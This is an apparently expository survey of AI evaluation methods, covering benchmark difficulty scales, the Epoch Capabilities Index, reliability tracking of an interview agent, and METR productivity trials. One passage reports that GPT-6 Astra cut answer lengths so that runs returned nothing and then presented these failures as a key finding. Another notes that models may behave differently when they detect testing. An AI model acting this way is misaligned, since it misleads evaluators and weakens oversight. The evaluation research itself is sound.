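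If only one of ten anchors has leaked, it will look much easier than expected from the other nine, and an evaluator can drop it. If all ten have leaked and become easier by the same amount, none will stand out, and the scores will fit easier anchors and a more able system equally well. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the scores, such as the ARC colour names in Gemini's reasoning.

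An old model kept as an anchor can't learn leaked answers, but it stops being useful when new questions are so hard that it gets them all wrong.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, raises a broader problem with the usual practice of estimating an item's difficulty from how many members of some population fail it. This works well with a large sample from a mostly static population, as with people. But there are few leading AI systems and they change constantly, so the difficulties may change too often to be useful. Burden adds that nobody knows which AI systems belong to the same population, for instance whether training the same architecture twice on the same data produces similar systems.

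If the Rasch formula were exactly right, a changing population would matter less, because the gap in difficulty between two items would be the same for everyone. But imagine a question about an obscure historical fact and another that requires a long calculation. Large models that answer immediately get the first right 73% of the time and the second 27%, which makes the calculation two units harder. Small models trained to reason step by step have the opposite results, which makes it two units easier. No shift of the scale can reconcile these, and an estimate from both groups together will depend on how many models of each kind the evaluator happened to include. (Belenchia's objection that difficulty is a relation between task and controller applies here too.)

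Burden therefore wants evaluators to compare systems with a fixed standard instead of with one another. He concedes that this is harder, because evaluators have to understand what they are measuring well enough to set the standard.

### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues replace the population with written descriptions. They define 18 scales, each with levels from 0 to "5 or more", and give a description and three sample questions for every level. Eleven scales concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five concern knowledge of particular fields. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

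A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Rating a question's length separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that a question is harder because it requires more advanced reasoning. A test-writer can make a question harder by including ten simple sums and requiring all ten answers to be right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only about 60% of the time, even though ten sums require no higher level of quantitative reasoning than one.

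Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question in it. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. According to the ratings, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, and several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

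Researchers estimate a system's ability on one scale using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one of interest. They plot the success rate at each level of that demand, and the ability is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester included 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and so the ability, would stay the same.

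The profiles of 15 language models support the example of the historian's fact and the long calculation. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length, including some small ones, did better on logic and quantities. These reasoning models also did better at modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model to predict its results on single questions from the ratings. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. For comparison, they trained another language model to make the same predictions from the text of each question.

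| Questions to predict | All models, from ratings | All models, from question text | GPT-4o, from ratings | o1, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

(The averages give more weight to more accurate models.)

The ratings are most useful on tasks that were not in the training data, which is where a general system most needs evaluation. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, differing on average by about 2 percentage points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A third predictor, based on the words in each question, did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks.

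Predictions for o1, the most capable of the 15 models, became much less accurate on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so there was little data on where they would fail. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the hardest questions again on a second scale, from 5 to 10. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the scales probably already need this extension.

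Testing more systems doesn't change a system's measured ability on these scales, which answers much of Burden's objection. The measurement now depends on the written levels and the rater that applies them. Zhou and colleagues expect better language models to improve the ratings, but a rater stricter than GPT-4o would change every system's measured ability unless someone re-rated the old questions. Some ratings also go out of date, because a question that was unusual when GPT-4o rated it may be common online a year later.

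### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a different aim. It gives each AI model one number, so that people can compare models that took different tests or were released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which treats a whole benchmark as if it were an item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

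C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. If all benchmarks had the same slope, this would be the Rasch formula in different units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

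Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although capability and difficulty depend on each other, a computer can estimate them together by searching for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models connect the benchmarks they took.

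Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's margin of error is the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

Fixed points are not enough to make scores comparable if few models have been run on both sets of tests. According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses the same method as Epoch AI, but the scores are not directly comparable because too few results connect Anthropic's benchmarks to the public ones.

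The estimates can also change when the models and benchmarks have not. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the models they had tested scored close to zero. Such scores show that a benchmark is hard but give little indication of how hard it is. The estimate improves only when more capable models arrive, so it depends on the changing population that Burden warned about.

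### The case for one number

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model's capabilities, but they defend the simplification by its results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, although it had been fitted to these same scores, which is an easier test than predicting new tasks. Their capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which they had not used to make the estimates, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

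Researchers who build such measures from different tests get similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with a measure based on a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, replaces the Epoch index with two alternatives in turn, and two of its findings keep the same direction both times.

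Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one number captures much of the difference between weak and strong models. But correlations tend to be higher when the models range widely in ability. Even when two measures correlate at 0.95, the best prediction of one from the other is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the same study, the best models improved by about 1.2 standard deviations a year. An error of 0.3 standard deviations therefore equals roughly three months of progress, enough to reverse the order of two leading models released within a few months of each other.

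The errors also vary by model family. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, and Lee used them to show that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

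### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the index. But Hong reports that on the tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which Epoch graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

If this work were one more benchmark in the index, the formula would predict equal scores for two models of equal capability. For them to score 65% and 82%, their capabilities would have to differ by about 4 points if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 11 points if it were as shallow as WeirdML. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

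The index had been a better guide a month earlier, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were 2 points apart on it and, according to Hong and colleagues, both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work. The 65% is the average share of requirements on a grading list that a model's output met, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this can make a whole report worthless even though the output fails only a few requirements on the list. An evaluator could estimate a difficulty for each requirement, as in the Rasch model, but six models are too few to do this reliably.

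The gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, but finds it weak at software engineering. A single number is useful for following progress over several years, but an employer choosing between two leading models would do better to test both on the work they need done.

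### Tasks without learning

These statistical models supply part of the task theory that Thórisson and colleagues wanted. The Epoch index compares benchmarks by difficulty, but a tester can't work out from a benchmark's difficulty how to make an easier version. The demand scales are more informative, since a tester can see that one question needs more logic and another more knowledge, and choose questions accordingly. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small subsets of benchmark questions that are cheaper to run. But the levels are judgements about text. Nobody can use them to calculate how half a second of sensor delay will affect a task, as one can for the car, and the scales don't yet cover navigation, images or robots.

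These models supply much less of a learner theory, because an ability profile describes what a system can do at the time of the test. Builder and Keeper, the two office assistants who finished with the same scores on invoices and travel claims, would get the same ability estimates on both jobs, even though one learns faster and the other forgets less. Zhou and colleagues include a scale for "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", but it rates how far a single question requires new concepts, not whether answering one question helps with the next.

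Learning during a test also violates the usual assumption that ability stays constant. Suppose a system answers 100 equally difficult questions, and its chance of success rises steadily from 27% to 73%. It gets about half of them right, so the Rasch formula gives it about the same ability estimate as a system that had a 50% chance throughout. The formula then predicts that both have about a 50% chance on another question of the same difficulty, although the system that learned now has a chance of about 73%.

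An evaluator could let ability change over time in the formula, but then the shift problem returns. If every system takes the questions in the same order, a rise from 27% to 73% could equally mean that ability grew by two units or that the later questions were two units easier. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to shuffle the questions for each system or give the later questions to copies that have not seen the earlier ones.

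She could also treat each monthly copy of a learner as a new test-taker, much as Epoch AI does with each new release. With good anchors, this would show how the learner's ability has changed, but she would need further experiments to find out which experience changed it.

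## Evidence from systems in use

When a company's AI agent deals with the public, engineers and suppliers keep changing it, and the people who score its work may change too. A change in its score may therefore come from a new scorer, or from a change in the task, the environment or the system.

### An agent that interviews job applicants

Zara is an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video call for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Zara conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week. From March to August 2026, micro1 had reviewers score recordings of some of these interviews. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses the scores to assess whether Zara became more reliable.

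The reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Their checklist covered nine aspects, including the structure of the conversation, delays before Zara spoke, and whether sound and picture matched. The main measure, the average of the nine scores, shows whether the conversation ran properly, but not whether the interview helped find a good candidate. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

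Zhang and Esposito report changes in the index in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how far an interview's score typically lies from the average.

### Separating the agent from its reviewers

In their model, the score that reviewer r gives an interview in batch t is

score = θₜ + γᵣ + ε.

Here θₜ is the agent's state, meaning its reliability at the time of that batch. The reviewer's severity, γᵣ, is negative for someone stricter than the reference reviewer. The last term, ε, covers anything peculiar to the interview, such as a poor connection, and any inconsistency in the scoring.

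As with ability and difficulty, the model needs an anchor, because a better agent with stricter reviewers could produce the same scores. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, so Zhang and Esposito set her severity to zero and measure everything on her scale. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each later batch. Both were judging the same agent in the same fortnight, so the difference between their averages shows how much stricter B was, provided that neither of them got the harder interviews. (A third reviewer scored part of one batch.)

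B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, a large gap compared with anything that happened to Zara. The batch an interview came from explains only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

The new reviewer hid most of the improvement over the summer:

| Change from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Agent's state, on A's scale | +0.48 |
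| Effect of B's joining | −0.34 |
| Unadjusted average | +0.13 |

(The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.) On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 interviews (43%), and 43% of −0.79 is −0.34. If B had replaced A completely, the unadjusted average would have fallen by about 0.3, and the company would have had no later scores from A to show that the agent had improved.

Over the whole period, from the end of March to 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The unadjusted scores had almost no trend.

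Reviewer B was stricter than reviewer A on some measures and more lenient on others. His scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than hers for delays but only 0.13 lower for conversation structure, and he flagged fewer critical failures in the same batches. The reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. A company that applied one correction to all the scores could therefore end up repairing the wrong part of its agent.

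The model also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, but the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. This matters less for the overall trend, because A's scores alone rise by 0.12 a month, close to the adjusted figure of 0.10. But if both reviewers gradually became more lenient, scores would rise just as they would if the agent had improved. Mixing some of the March recordings into the August batch without telling the reviewers could test this, because higher scores for the same recordings would show that the reviewers had become more lenient.

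Companies that use language models as judges face the same problem. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of a judge as a new reviewer by running it alongside the old version for a while.

### What the index left out

Much of the improvement was in conversation structure, where reviewers found at least one fault in 63% of interviews in March and 23% by August. Mismatches between sound and picture fell from 16% of interviews to almost none. Four of the nine aspects, including how Zara handled interruptions, did not change detectably.

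Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5%. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before a major release on 12 April with the two after it. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations and the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, so Zara may have got better at ordinary interviews while failing badly more often.

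Zara may not have caused some of those failures. In August, an engineer noted that when an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, the system started a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer who watched the damaged recording could easily have blamed the agent. Nobody knows how long this fault had been present.

A checklist can also miss a problem. The company tested changes on a separate channel before release, and starting in mid-May, reviewers' overall impression there fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9. The index fell by only 0.13 standard deviations because the checklist did not include what the reviewers disliked.

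### How long a reading stays useful

The company recorded three releases that could have altered Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. But the largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The April release may have taken several batches to show its full effect. Engineers may also have changed a setting that the company's records don't cover, or the supplier may have updated the underlying model without renaming it.

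The applicants were changing too. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. B had joined one batch before the jump, so having a colleague may have changed A's standards.

A company that stops testing therefore becomes less sure about its agent, even if it releases nothing new. Zhang and Esposito model the agent's state as taking a random step every week, with variance q. If the estimate has variance P just after the last test, it has variance P + qh after h weeks. They treat the estimate as out of date once its standard deviation reaches D, the size of change that the company cares about. This happens after

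h = (D² − P)/q weeks.

They estimate from the movement between releases that a typical weekly step is 0.086 standard deviations, so q is about 0.0074. Their published forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. They set D to 0.20, the largest of the three changes in the index, which came at the April release. The result is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks. By then, if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the agent is at least 0.20 better or worse than the last estimate is roughly one in three.

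Because the formula squares D, the time a company can wait before testing again depends heavily on how large a change matters to it. A company that cares about a change of 0.10 would have to test again after about a week, while one that cares only about a change of 0.40 could wait 21 weeks.

The evidence for q is also thin. With D at 0.20, the 95% range for the answer is 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement between releases comes from the jump in late May, and without it the remaining batches are consistent with no movement. If the agent changes in rare jumps, a reading stays accurate until the next jump and is then suddenly wrong, rather than losing accuracy gradually. Five weeks is better understood as a rough warning for this one agent than as a general limit on how long evaluations stay accurate.

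Zhang and Esposito also derive how often a company should test. If sampling error is small, the cheapest interval is

√(2c/(κq)) weeks,

where c is the cost of scoring a batch and κ reflects how much it costs to act on a wrong estimate. If q is four times as large, the company should test twice as often. They don't know c and κ for micro1, so they give no figure.

All the possible changes to Zara that they discuss come from engineers, suppliers or applicants. An agent that also learned from every interview would have one more source of change between tests.

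### Complaints, and the authors' position

Complaints from applicants provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Between May and September, the number of support tickets about interviews did not fall and may have risen slightly, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, and tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

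This is consistent with the rise in the adjusted index, but it can't show how much better Zara became. Many people who have a bad interview never complain, and different kinds of applicants may complain at different rates. The mix of applicants also changed, from 79% referrals for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

One of the authors, Esposito, has a stake in the result as micro1's chief economist, a position given in the company's announcement of an online event, *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026). The paper does report findings unfavorable to the company, such as the spring rise in critical failures, and it doesn't claim that the reviews improved Zara. Still, its conclusions would be more convincing if an outside team reached them from the same recordings.

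### Whether ChatGPT got worse in 2023

In 2023, many users had become convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and comparisons with its earlier version caused a public dispute. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. When asked how many numbers in a range had a certain arithmetical property, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

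The questions had stayed the same, so the service had changed. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that GPT-4 had lost any ability. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they replied to an earlier version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A test containing only primes would give the March version nearly full marks and the June version nearly none, although neither could tell primes from composites.

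On a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version scored 51.1%. The June version called nearly 99% of these numbers composite, so it still did hardly any better than guessing. The March score is well above chance, which seems to contradict the reply.

The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which only about 5% have no factor below 30. A model that called every number with a factor below 30 composite and all others prime would score about 97% on the revised test, but it would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The March version may have been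 using an imperfect form of this shortcut.

It is less clear what happened to that skill by June. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version did not, and its answers averaged 4. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models acquire their abilities in an expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat, and that later, cheaper training changes how the models respond. In a talk that October, they said that slightly different prompts could still bring out the ability.

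Their general point is right, because a worse answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model couldn't give a better one. To show that a model had lost an ability, a tester would have to try many prompts and fail with all of them. They also accept that this doesn't help a user whose prompt has stopped working. A company that built a product around the March version would still have had worse results, whatever the cause.

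A test's scoring method can also make a harmless change look like a decline. In the programming tests, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it ran unedited, so these answers failed even when the code itself may have been fine. With GPT-3.5, the scoring method instead lowered the earlier March result. When asked whether a number was prime, the model tended to answer "No" first and then conclude from its reasoning that the number was prime, but the test counted the first answer.

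Comparing two dates also can't show when a change happened or how much a service varied in between. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. Zhang and Esposito cite two later comparisons, both from 2026, one of which tracked harmful behaviour across eight model releases. But OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months at a time, so researchers who later think of a better prompt may be unable to test it on the March version.

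### METR's trials with experienced developers

Records like these describe how a system behaves, but a company usually wants to know what difference it makes to the work. METR tested this in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

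The effect of AI is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. S came out at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had shortened them by 20%.

METR also used the forecasts to adjust its estimate of the slowdown. Simple averages put it at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without it. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The correction was possible only because METR had collected the forecasts before the coin flip, when nobody knew which tasks would get AI.

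Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result everywhere. The developers were working on large, old projects with strict quality standards, which they knew very well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Someone starting a small project might have saved time with the same tools. The researchers also noted that people who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to join such a trial, a problem that became much worse in the next trial.

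### When participants won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results suggest that AI had begun to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
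| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

But METR does not trust the measured size of the change. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that people's habits changed along with the tools. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

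An invented example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks. Five take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other five take 4 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. All ten would take 30 hours without AI and 15 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only one of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 14 hours without AI and 11 with it, a saving of 21%. Even with a fair coin flip, the trial misses most of the benefit because the developer never submitted most of the tasks that AI speeds up.

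Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that the trial is only very weak evidence of how large it is. The two trials are also hard to compare, because the participants, their choice of tasks and their pay changed along with the tools. Part of that change was a reaction to the tools, much as spammers react to a filter.

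METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't choose an easier task, and nobody had to work without AI. However, the result applies to only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

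Surveys are cheaper, but the first trial gives a good reason to doubt them. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### What records and trials can establish

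Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report an accuracy of 94%. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout, so it can find out whether the system improved on the earlier standard of care. In Hospital B, doctors use the system where they find it helpful, and the hospital keeps no record of when they overrule it. Hospital B can't tell whether the system improved care, because the patients for whom doctors chose to use it may differ from the rest.

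Micro1 is in a similar position to Hospital B when it asks whether its reviews improved Zara. It reviewed interviews throughout the period, so it has no time without reviews for comparison. If engineers had been acting on the reviewers' findings, code changes might have clustered soon after each batch. Zhang and Esposito found that 63% of the changes came within a week of a batch's typical sign-off date, compared with the 67% expected if changes were made at random times. This test is too weak to rule out an effect. To find out, the company would have had to record which finding led to each change and deliberately vary how much it reviewed.

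More access doesn't necessarily solve the problem. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check those interpretations.

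Unlike trials, records cover real work over months, including faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the overwritten recordings. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so tests are a weaker guide to its behaviour in use. Trials are better at establishing causes, but their results hold for the people and tasks studied and the tools of the time. METR's figure of +19% was probably out of date within a year for the same kind of developer.

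A company can combine the two by randomising part of its normal work. When micro1 releases a new version of Zara, it could randomly send half of the applicants to the old version for two weeks and have the same reviewers score both without knowing which version they are scoring. On average, the applicants, time period and reviewers would then be the same for both versions. Single interviews vary by about 0.89 standard deviations within a batch, so with 150 scored interviews for each version, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.10. That would be just small enough to detect a change as large as the one in April.

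Some applicants would have to use the worse version for two weeks, and the company wouldn't know beforehand which version that was. The comparison also wouldn't detect any change that affected both versions equally. If the supplier updated the model behind them, both averages would move together. To find out why, the company would need a copy of the model that the supplier couldn't change.
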